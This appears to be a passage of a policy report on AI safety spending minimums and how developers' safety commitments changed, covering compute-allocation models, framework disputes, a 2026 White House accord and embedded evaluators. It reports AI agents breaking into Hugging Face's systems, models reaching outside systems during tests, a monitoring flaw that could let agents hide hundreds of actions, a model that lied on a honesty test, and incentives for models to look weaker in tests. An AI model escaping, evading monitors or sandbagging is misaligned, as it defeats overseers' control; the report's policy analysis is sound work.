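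Accounting rules can discourage safety work too. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (Casper, Bailey and Schreier, 2025) proposes principles for laws that apply only to models above a certain cost or amount of compute. Under these principles, the accounting rules should be hard to game and work the same way everywhere, without discouraging developers from reducing risks. For example, if compute for safety testing counted toward the threshold, a developer near it could avoid the law by testing less.

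### Whether customers or capability research should pay

A developer that devotes a larger share of its compute to safety has to take it from something else. Gan's *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* models a regulator that makes this choice for one developer, starting with 50 percent of compute on capability research, 5 percent on safety and 45 percent on serving customers. The developer faces the same 18-month transition and 75 percent chance of catastrophe as in Gan's model of the race. The regulator tries to lower that chance while limiting how much service customers lose and how long new capabilities are delayed.

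In the model, half of safety learning needs no dedicated compute because the developer learns from AI models already in use. The other half grows with the square root of the safety share, s. Relative to a 5 percent share, the speed of learning is 1/2 + 1/2 × √(s/5%). Doubling the share to 10 percent therefore speeds up learning by only about a fifth, and quadrupling it to 20 percent does so by half.

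If the compute for safety research is taken from customers, capability research continues on schedule and customers get less service until the 18 months are over. If it is taken from capability research, each new level of capability arrives later, which gives safety research more time before the dangerous stages but also keeps the developer at each of them for longer. On balance, in Gan's main case, a unit of safety compute taken from capability research reduces cumulative hazard by 25 percent more than a unit taken from customers.

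Customers also lose from the delay, because they get better models later and may have to wait for the compute that capability research will release when it finishes. If they can use all of that compute, they lose more service by waiting, and taking compute for safety from customers reduces more hazard per unit of service lost than taking it from capability research (0.084 against 0.062). If they can use none of it, capability research is the better source (0.111 against 0.084). The better source changes when customers would end up with about 63.5 percent of all compute.

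Where safety compute should come from also depends on how much compute capability research already has. Under Gan's rule, if research has more than about 64 percent, taking compute from it causes so little delay that safety compute should always come from there. Anthropic's prospectus reports that at least 62 percent of its 2025 compute spending went to uses other than serving paying customers, as did at least 73 percent in the first half of 2026. If all of that was research, safety compute should come from customers under the first figure and from research under the second. But both figures include free users and internal use, so the research share could be below 64 percent in either period. Gan's result also depends on a judgment about how quickly extra service loses its value to customers, so a law that fixed the source of safety compute for years would rest on weak evidence.

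A racing developer that needs more compute for safety would rather take it from customers than from capability research, as it does in Gan's model of the race. AI Futures Project's 70 percent customer minimum prevents this. With 70 percent of compute going to customers and 25 percent to safety, nearly all the extra safety compute has to come from capability research. A safety minimum with no customer minimum lets the developer choose where to take the compute from.

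### Fixing the share in advance

Gan also compares ways to allocate the safety compute over time. Under each rule below, customers give up 11.5 percent of the value of their service during the 18 months, and capability research continues at the same pace.

| Rule | Safety share of all compute | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 5% throughout | 75% |
| One constant share | 14.8% throughout | 57.7% |
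| Two stages | 25.8%, then 5% after the first 30% of capability gains | 52.1% |
| Twelve stages | More than a third, falling to 5% by the halfway point | 51.0% |

Using compute for safety early protects against more of the later danger. It also takes less away from customers, because the first models are weaker and the developer has fewer chips.

A regulator would have to choose a share before it knew how well safety research works. Gan tests this with 13 versions of the technology, looking for the constant share with the least bad worst case. In the ten versions where safety work doesn't advance capability, the chance of catastrophe under that share is within 0.3 percentage points of what a fully informed regulator could achieve by picking the best constant share from the same list. The productivity of safety research barely changes which share is best.

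The result is different when safety research also advances capability. A regulator that didn't know this could be almost 6 percentage points worse off, because it would demand less safety work than customers could afford. In the model, finding out whether safety work speeds up capability is therefore worth more than finding out how productive it is. The answer would also help auditors, who have to make the same judgment when they classify projects.

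These small losses come from comparing one constant share with another. Keeping the share constant at all leads to a larger loss, about 6.7 percentage points compared with the twelve-stage rule. Like Gan's model of the race, this model can't be used to predict whether a developer would exceed a minimum, because the developer in it always follows the regulator's instructions.

### Minimums that rise with compute or risk

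A minimum set as a share of current compute grows as the developer buys more chips, whereas OpenAI's pledge of 20 percent of its compute did not. Developers can still treat such a minimum as enough, because a company that aims for exactly 8 percent can keep aiming for 8 percent of a larger total.

Announcing an increase in advance might do more to discourage developers from cutting safety spending. A developer spending 12 percent on safety could save money by dropping to a 5 percent minimum, but if it knew the minimum would rise to 25 percent in two years, it would soon have to rehire the researchers it let go. AI Futures Project would raise the minimum once the published research was producing safety progress without too much capability progress, rather than on a fixed date. A developer that wanted to avoid the 25 percent minimum would then have a reason to keep the research from meeting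 that condition.

A rising minimum also conflicts with Gan's result that safety compute should come early. AI Futures Project starts the minimum low to limit the damage from early mistakes. It also expects time late in the transition to be more valuable, because more capable AI can help with safety research. Gan's main case holds the productivity of safety research constant. The result would reverse only if that productivity more than tripled over the 18 months, and it might need to rise further. People who expect AI to do most safety research may find such growth plausible, and they have a good argument for a rising minimum.

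A law could tie the minimum to what models can do instead of to dates. ptd's proposal for 25 percent uses a score on a capability index as the trigger. The think tank IFP suggests a related rule that would give companies incentives to move resources out of automated AI research once that research passed a risk threshold. Companies could move those resources into serving customers or building applications, so the rule wouldn't guarantee any extra safety research. Both triggers give developers a reason to make their models look weaker in tests. AI Futures Project thinks auditors could detect this by training the models further on research tasks and having AI systems review the company's work for signs of cheating.

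In the long run, the group would prefer to limit risk directly instead of using spending shares. Outside assessors would estimate each company's chance of causing an existential catastrophe, and the law might cap it at about 1 percent a month. Companies could meet the cap in whatever way worked best, including ways that don't count toward a safety spending share, such as choosing a safer but less efficient design.

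A risk limit can still become a target. Under a limit of 1 percent a month, a company running a 0.5 percent risk has room to move faster, and competition gives it a reason to. If three companies each ran a 1 percent monthly risk for 17 months, and the risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 40 percent. If all three stayed at 0.5 percent, it would be about 23 percent. AI Futures Project also recognizes that a monthly limit rewards companies for being safe this month and may give them little reason to pay for research that takes years.

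## How developers' safety practices changed after they published commitments

Developers publish much more about their safety practices than about their budgets, and anyone can compare successive versions of a company's policy. The record of what companies do after they announce a minimum is therefore longer for practices than for spending, although nobody can observe what they would have done without the minimum.

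### Shortfalls on the 2023 White House commitments

The eight commitments that the White House secured in 2023 include red-teaming (attacking a model to find its weaknesses), rewarding outsiders who report flaws, and protecting model weights, the learned numbers that a thief would need to run a copy of the model. Apple signed in 2024, becoming the 16th company to do so. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* draws 30 yes-or-no indicators from the wording of the commitments. Two researchers independently scored every company on each indicator, using only what the company had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76 percent of the 480 scores, and the whole team settled the rest.

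On average, a company met 53 percent of the indicators. OpenAI met 83 percent, Anthropic 80, Google 77 and Apple 13. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, where the average was 17 percent and 11 companies scored zero. (The study's detailed results give Palantir full marks here instead of zero, which would raise the average to 23 percent.) They also did poorly on rewarding outside reports of flaws, averaging 34 percent, and on red-teaming, averaging 35. The highest average, 92 percent for marking AI-made audio and images, is misleading because many companies passed simply by making neither.

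All 16 companies described what their AI models can do, which helps to sell them. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information about risks with the government. This roughly matches the market models' prediction that, without penalties, companies can be relied on only for the parts of a promise they would have carried out anyway.

A company can score low and still have kept its promises, because only one of the eight commitments required public reporting. A company that guards its model weights well has some reason to keep the details secret, since they could help thieves. The scoring can also be generous. Meta received a point for protecting children because it works with child-safety groups, even though encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child abuse.

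The scores can't show a ceiling effect either. A company gets one point for an indicator whether it does the minimum that counts or ten times as much, and nobody scored the companies before they signed. The seven that signed in July 2023 averaged 69 percent, compared with 45 percent for the eight that signed that September. The researchers suspect that the early group's business practices already fitted the commitments better. If so, the gap reflects which companies chose to sign first more than any effect of signing.

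### Disputes over companies' own frameworks

Safety frameworks are more specific than the White House commitments, so a breach should be easier to recognize. Model Republic describes three disputed cases tracked by the Midas Project, which monitors AI companies' policies.

* In August 2025 xAI said it would not deploy a model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released a coding model that scored 71.9 percent, arguing that the limit didn't apply to a model designed for coding.
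* In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, the first model it had rated as highly capable in cybersecurity. Critics said OpenAI's framework then required safeguards against misalignment, meaning a model acting against its developer's intentions. OpenAI replied that the wording was ambiguous, and that it had meant those safeguards only for models that can also work alone for long periods. It had no robust way to test for that ability.
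* The same month, Google updated the "Deep Think" mode of its Gemini 3 model. The new version scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where the standard Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1, but Google at first pointed to safety evaluations of the earlier model. It later said it had done more tests, which had confirmed that the update was safe to launch.

xAI's release is a shortfall on any plain reading of its limit. The other two cases depend on what a phrase in the framework requires, and no outside body could settle that before the company released its model. A company deciding such a question for itself has a commercial reason to choose the reading that lets it release on time.

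xAI later released Grok 4.1 Thinking, which Model Republic puts at 49 percent, just inside the limit of 50. This looks like bunching, but one model can't establish it. xAI may have trained the model until it passed and then stopped, or the score may have landed there by chance. And if xAI reduced lying in order to pass, the limit raised its safety effort even if it also told the company when to stop.

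### What Anthropic removed from its policy

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, first published in September 2023, was the model for many other frameworks. *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.2* (2025) described it as a public commitment not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards keep the risk acceptable. Version 3.0 dropped that commitment in February 2026. Williams and Freund describe the changes in *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, published by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI).

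| Subject | Before February 2026 | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Pausing | Implied promise to pause if Anthropic can't keep risk acceptable | No such promise |
| Security able to stop state-backed thieves | Anthropic's own requirement for future models | A recommendation to the whole industry |
| AI that can replace a junior researcher | Anthropic must explain how it has made the risk acceptable | No requirement until a higher threshold |
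| Existing safeguards against chemical and biological weapons | Required | Still required |
| New duties | | A risk report every three to six months, and public safety goals that aren't binding |

Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for its new policy. Its tests often couldn't establish whether a model had crossed a danger threshold, so the results didn't persuade other companies or governments to act. The US government had moved slowly on safety, and one company acting alone might not be able to achieve some of the safeguards planned for later models. In the policy, Anthropic also argued that if a careful developer paused while others carried on, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. In a statement quoted by Firstpost, the company blamed "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation.

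Holden Karnofsky, who led the revision, gave another reason for it, according to Model Republic. He said the old policy had created enormous pressure to declare that Anthropic's models lacked dangerous abilities, because admitting they had them could have forced a ruinous slowdown. He doesn't believe the company made unreasonable decisions under that pressure. But a commitment that could force a developer to slow down if it finds a danger gives it a reason not to look very hard, much as a spending minimum gives it a reason to relabel projects.

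In this revision, Anthropic kept its existing safeguards but lowered the minimum for future models before it had to meet that minimum, so the change was neither a ceiling effect nor, strictly, a shortfall. Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: keep the promise and pause, keep it but use an escape clause, or drop it openly. They prefer the last, but regret that releasing a model without adequate safeguards will now do less damage to Anthropic's reputation. They would have liked Anthropic to commit to minimum staffing or investment for its new safety goals. That would have added an input commitment to a policy made almost entirely of practice commitments.

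Anthropic had adjusted its minimum before. The changelog in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) records that in October 2024 it replaced a rule to use 1 percent of compute when drawing out a model's full abilities in tests with an instruction to match the effort of a likely attacker, with no set figure. On May 14, 2025, Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the list of thieves that its next security standard had to stop. It put that standard into effect for a new model eight days later. Anthropic argued that few employees could steal a model and that the danger from weapons came mainly from large numbers of outside users. That may be correct, but the timing is also consistent with Anthropic lowering its minimum to a level it could meet.

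People still disagree about how firm the promise to pause was. Karnofsky points out in his post *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that Anthropic could always revise the policy, and had said it might do so if other developers didn't make similar commitments. He accepts that Anthropic is responsible for the impression that it had bound itself. A commenter on the LessWrong copy of the post recalls Anthropic employees saying more than a dozen times that the policy was binding. If recruits and customers favored Anthropic because they thought the promise was firm, while its managers treated it as conditional, the company got credit for more than it had committed to.

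The old policy may still have increased safety work while it lasted. Anthropic credits it with speeding up the development of classifiers that block questions about weapons, but Anthropic is judging its own policy, and its researchers might have built the classifiers anyway. The policy's influence on other companies is easier to verify. Anthropic notes that OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted broadly similar frameworks within months, and Williams and Freund count 11 companies that have followed Anthropic's example. This is the best example of one developer's commitment leading others to make their own.

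### Clauses that let a developer follow a riskier rival

Several frameworks allow a developer to relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally capable model with weaker ones. The argument is that once a dangerous model is available, one more adds little risk. In *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors*, Williams, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) found explicit or implied versions of this provision in six of the 13 frameworks then in existence: those of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon.

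OpenAI's clause has the most conditions. The company must rigorously confirm what the rival has done, judge that relaxing won't meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and announce the change. It must also remain more protective than the rival and share information to support that claim. Meta built the idea into its thresholds, which count a model as critical only if a catastrophe wouldn't happen without that model.

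Suppose four equally popular models stop 99, 97, 95 and 80 percent of attempts to get help with a weapon. If the developers of the three safer models relax their safeguards until each stops 81 percent, each model is still more protective than the weakest one. If attackers choose a model at random, their average success rate rises from 7.25 to 19.25 percent. If every attacker already knows about the weakest model and uses it, the rate is 20 percent before and after the change. OpenAI's condition about overall risk would forbid the change if attackers choose at random and allow it if they all use the weakest model, but a developer would have trouble finding out which they do.

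Williams and colleagues doubt that attackers always know which model is weakest or can easily switch to it, and they point out that two models can be more useful to an attacker than one. Developers also know little about each other's safeguards. The argument is even weaker for accidents, such as harmful health advice, because the damage grows with the number of people using poorly protected models. Williams and colleagues find it hard to imagine an airline persuading a regulator to let it cut safety measures because a competitor had caused more deaths.

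These clauses could produce a ceiling even if no one announced a low minimum. The least careful developer would set the level, and the others would do only slightly more. Williams and colleagues analyze what the clauses permit but give no example of a company using one, so for now the only evidence of this risk is the clauses' wording.

Competition probably helped the clauses spread. Anthropic's 2023 policy allowed the company to loosen its restrictions only in an extreme emergency, and Anthropic broadened this exception in October 2024. Google DeepMind and Meta published related language in February 2025, and OpenAI did so in April. Imitation may explain part of this sequence. Promises made at the Seoul summit also help explain the timing, because they led several companies to publish their first frameworks in early 2025.

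Anthropic's current policy starts from a lower level and moves up under stated conditions. For models that can automate or dramatically accelerate AI research, version 3.4 commits Anthropic to delay development if necessary when it has a clear lead, or when it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can show that it has contained the risk of catastrophe. If Anthropic has four close rivals and each independently has an 80 percent chance of being able to show this, the chance that all four can is 41 percent. Anthropic has not committed to delay in a close race with even one careless rival, although it says it would strongly consider doing so. The policy also commits Anthropic to make a significant effort to match a rival's better safeguards when it can adopt them at similar cost. Williams and Freund welcome this commitment as support for a race to the top.

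The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) concludes that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta have all weakened or abandoned pledges to pause unilaterally. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators in six areas, using public documents and a survey. They judged the companies against absolute standards, chose their own weights, and kept their individual grades confidential. Anthropic received the highest grade, a C+.

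Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* notes that the institute has long campaigned for strong action against catastrophic AI risk and that several panel members share its concerns. The French developer Mistral, which came last, told Axios that the method penalizes companies that let customers download their models and add their own safeguards. A different panel might have given higher grades. The finding on pledges depends less on the panel's views, because readers can compare the old and new policies, and GovAI's researchers documented much of the same retreat.

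### A second policy for state law

Anthropic could have submitted its Responsible Scaling Policy as the safety framework that California law requires, but just before the law took effect, it published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework instead. Model Republic reports that the new framework, which the state can enforce, defines levels of risk but attaches no binding safeguards to them, whereas the voluntary policy at the time specified safeguards in detail.

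Under the law, a developer that breaks a promise in its legal framework can owe up to $1 million per violation, which gives it a reason to promise little there. That fine is small for a company of Anthropic's size, but a finding that it broke the law could do more damage. Anthropic says it wants to keep its voluntary policy focused on its most important measures against catastrophe and to handle legal definitions elsewhere. Model Republic also cites Dean Ball's argument that a law without detailed requirements has an advantage because the technology is changing too fast for legislators to know the best standards.

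There is no good evidence that the law caused Anthropic to weaken its voluntary policy. The change came soon after the law took effect, which is consistent with a legal ceiling, but Anthropic had been free to revise the policy before the law existed, and it complained of too little regulation and too much competition. The law may even explain part of the improvement in the new policy. Williams and Freund observe that Anthropic's risk reports cover much of what California's law and the European code of practice already expect companies to provide.

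### Whether the 2026 accord asks for anything new

The White House accord of September 2026 is the closest thing AI has to a common safety minimum. AI Central's claim that every signatory already did what it asks is too strong. The Future of Life Institute had found no evidence of a meaningful safety team at xAI by June, and it advised both Meta and Google DeepMind to set up audits. The accord's layers include an internal team and an outside auditor, so if the index is right, at least three of the six signatories had something to add. (xAI didn't answer the institute's survey, though, so it may have had staff that the panel couldn't see.)

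OpenAI and Anthropic were already closer to the accord. OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing* traces the company's use of outside evaluators to GPT-4. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), each participating company let METR test its most capable internal models and gave METR private information about how it monitored its own use of AI.

In the summer of 2026, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, checked whether OpenAI's controls worked, rather than testing a model's abilities. They found a flaw that could have let AI agents hide hundreds of actions from OpenAI's monitoring, according to The Straits Times' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI’s AI monitoring system in pilot review*. OpenAI said it had fixed the problems in its working safeguards. Such an audit can therefore improve safety even at a company that already has every layer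 the accord lists.

How much the accord requires depends on details that it leaves out. NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) notes that the accord doesn't establish who will choose the auditors or what standards they will apply. The text quoted in The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) ends by stating that the companies "are committed to doing this", though critics have attacked its use of "believe" and "should". A signatory would clearly break its word by hiring no auditor, but it might not if it hired a friendly auditor for a week.

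The accord also sets a lower standard than some signatories had just proposed. AI Central points out that Anthropic's chief executive had called that month for slower development and evaluators placed inside companies, and that OpenAI had dropped its opposition to safety bills in California. The accord's standard is probably above current practice at xAI and below what Anthropic and OpenAI had said they would do. Under those conditions, a common minimum could lead some firms to do more on safety and others to do less.

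Incidents and politics explain the accord better than competition does. It followed a series of disclosures that AI models from Anthropic, Meta and OpenAI had reached outside systems during tests, and it specifically calls for companies to keep their models from hacking. Trump, who has resisted new safety rules, told reporters that AI firms should police themselves, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. A voluntary accord let the companies respond to public alarm without new legal duties. Nolan (2026) reported in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private* that the companies had already agreed in August to let the government review frontier models.

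Competition may matter more from now on. According to *AISN #83* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the accord's signatories are six US companies, so any signatory that does expensive extra work still faces Chinese and European rivals that haven't signed.

### Promises to let evaluators inside

In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei committed Anthropic to giving outside evaluators ongoing access similar to an employee's. The evaluators would check whether the company follows its own safety practices, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks. No law or agreement required this promise, and Anthropic made it without waiting for its rivals.

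Amodei gave two reasons for the promise. AI had begun to speed up its own development, and agents from OpenAI, a competitor, had broken into Hugging Face's systems. He argued that every developer should act as if that breach had happened to it.

Sam Altman soon pledged that OpenAI would do the same, and on November 16 it announced agreements with four organizations. thezvi describes the terms.

| Organization | What it examines | Main limits |
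|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models could secretly work against OpenAI's intentions, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six researchers for four months |
| METR | Misbehavior in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | That run only, with a broader study still under discussion |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Six weeks, with no publication of results on internal-only models |
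| Goodfire | The inner workings of models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The assessors get far less access than an employee would. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that none of them can read the company's internal messages and that only two seem able to talk to staff. Apollo must involve OpenAI before it has substantive conversations with employees who haven't been approved. It can publish what employees tell it only if OpenAI confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments, which was the first job Amodei gave to embedded evaluators. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had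 recently fired also regard the agreements as a retreat from Altman's pledge.

According to UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety*, OpenAI can withhold information for security or intellectual property reasons, but has agreed not to do so merely because a finding is unfavorable. Assessors can ask to speak to employees who aren't on the approved list. Apollo called the project an ambitious first step. OpenAI said that no standards yet exist for this kind of evaluation and that it expects to deepen its relationships with assessors over time.

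The agreements give outside researchers more access than OpenAI allowed in the summer, when METR and Redwood each sent one researcher for three weeks, under escort. They could publish only a broad summary and couldn't independently disclose what OpenAI had removed from it. Apollo's team is larger and stays longer, will publish two reports, and can explain how any redactions affect its conclusions. Even so, OpenAI has so far fallen short of its own promise.

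This case is also the closest thing to a ceiling effect in the record of AI companies' safety practices. Altman promised employee-like access on September 12, but the September 29 accord asked only for independent assessments of safety controls. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that when OpenAI announced the November agreements, it said they supported its commitments under the accord. thezvi thinks the agreements plausibly meet the accord, and notes that OpenAI didn't mention Altman's stronger pledge. After promising more, OpenAI may have found a lower common standard that it could cite instead.

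But OpenAI had other reasons to limit access. The Straits Times reports that AI companies worry about evaluators taking secrets to rivals. Mikita Balesni, one of the fired researchers, recalls that outside auditors had to negotiate with OpenAI for small improvements in access despite Altman's pledge. OpenAI might have offered the same terms even if nobody had signed the accord in September. The case for a ceiling effect will be much stronger if, in later phases, access stops growing once it satisfies the accord and OpenAI cites the accord as the reason.

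Competition probably encouraged Altman to match a rival's promise within days, as advocates of a race to the top would hope. It also made the promise harder to keep, because evaluators most need to see the code and training methods that a competitor would most like to have. Political pressure may also have played a part. California sued OpenAI over its safety record in the same week as the announcement, and the breach at Hugging Face had already given the company a strong reason to show that outsiders could inspect its work.

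### Pauses and delays in training

OpenAI halted reinforcement learning for two weeks after the same breach. The breach explains the pause better than any earlier commitment does, since OpenAI had just learned that its controls didn't work. OpenAI also had a business reason to stop, because another escape could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and new regulation.

Anthropic later delayed training a powerful model for security reasons, a decision that is harder to attribute to one event. The company had already withdrawn its promise to pause, so the delay went beyond its written minimum. If companies treated their published policies as ceilings, withdrawing the promise should have made such a delay less likely. Perhaps it did, and Anthropic would otherwise have stopped sooner or for longer. The case at least shows that a developer can exceed its minimum within a year of lowering it.

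Amodei argues that extra time from slowing down has only recently become useful. Earlier models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently on their own, so studying them would have taught researchers little about controlling dangerous ones. Current models do misbehave in ways that researchers can study, and Amodei thinks an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. But the evaluators are the only measure his essay commits Anthropic to adopting on its own. Limits on the pace of development would come in a later step and require the whole industry to coordinate, with government support where antitrust or other laws are an obstacle. This is consistent with the race models, in which a developer that slows down alone falls behind its rivals.

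AI Central argues that the leading developers' safety campaign works as regulatory capture, because established companies can afford the rules they propose and smaller ones can't. Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, has also called the campaign a way to keep competitors out. This criticism is more persuasive about proposed regulations than about a delay that a company imposes on itself, because the delay burdens only that company.

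The objection that such a short pause has little effect is harder to answer. Two weeks is less than 3 percent of the 18-month transition in Gan's model of the race. OpenAI's pause covered only one kind of training on some of its models, and researchers could keep designing the next run during it. A short pause can still be worthwhile if the company uses it to fix a known flaw, as OpenAI said it did, but it gives safety research very little extra time to catch up with capability.
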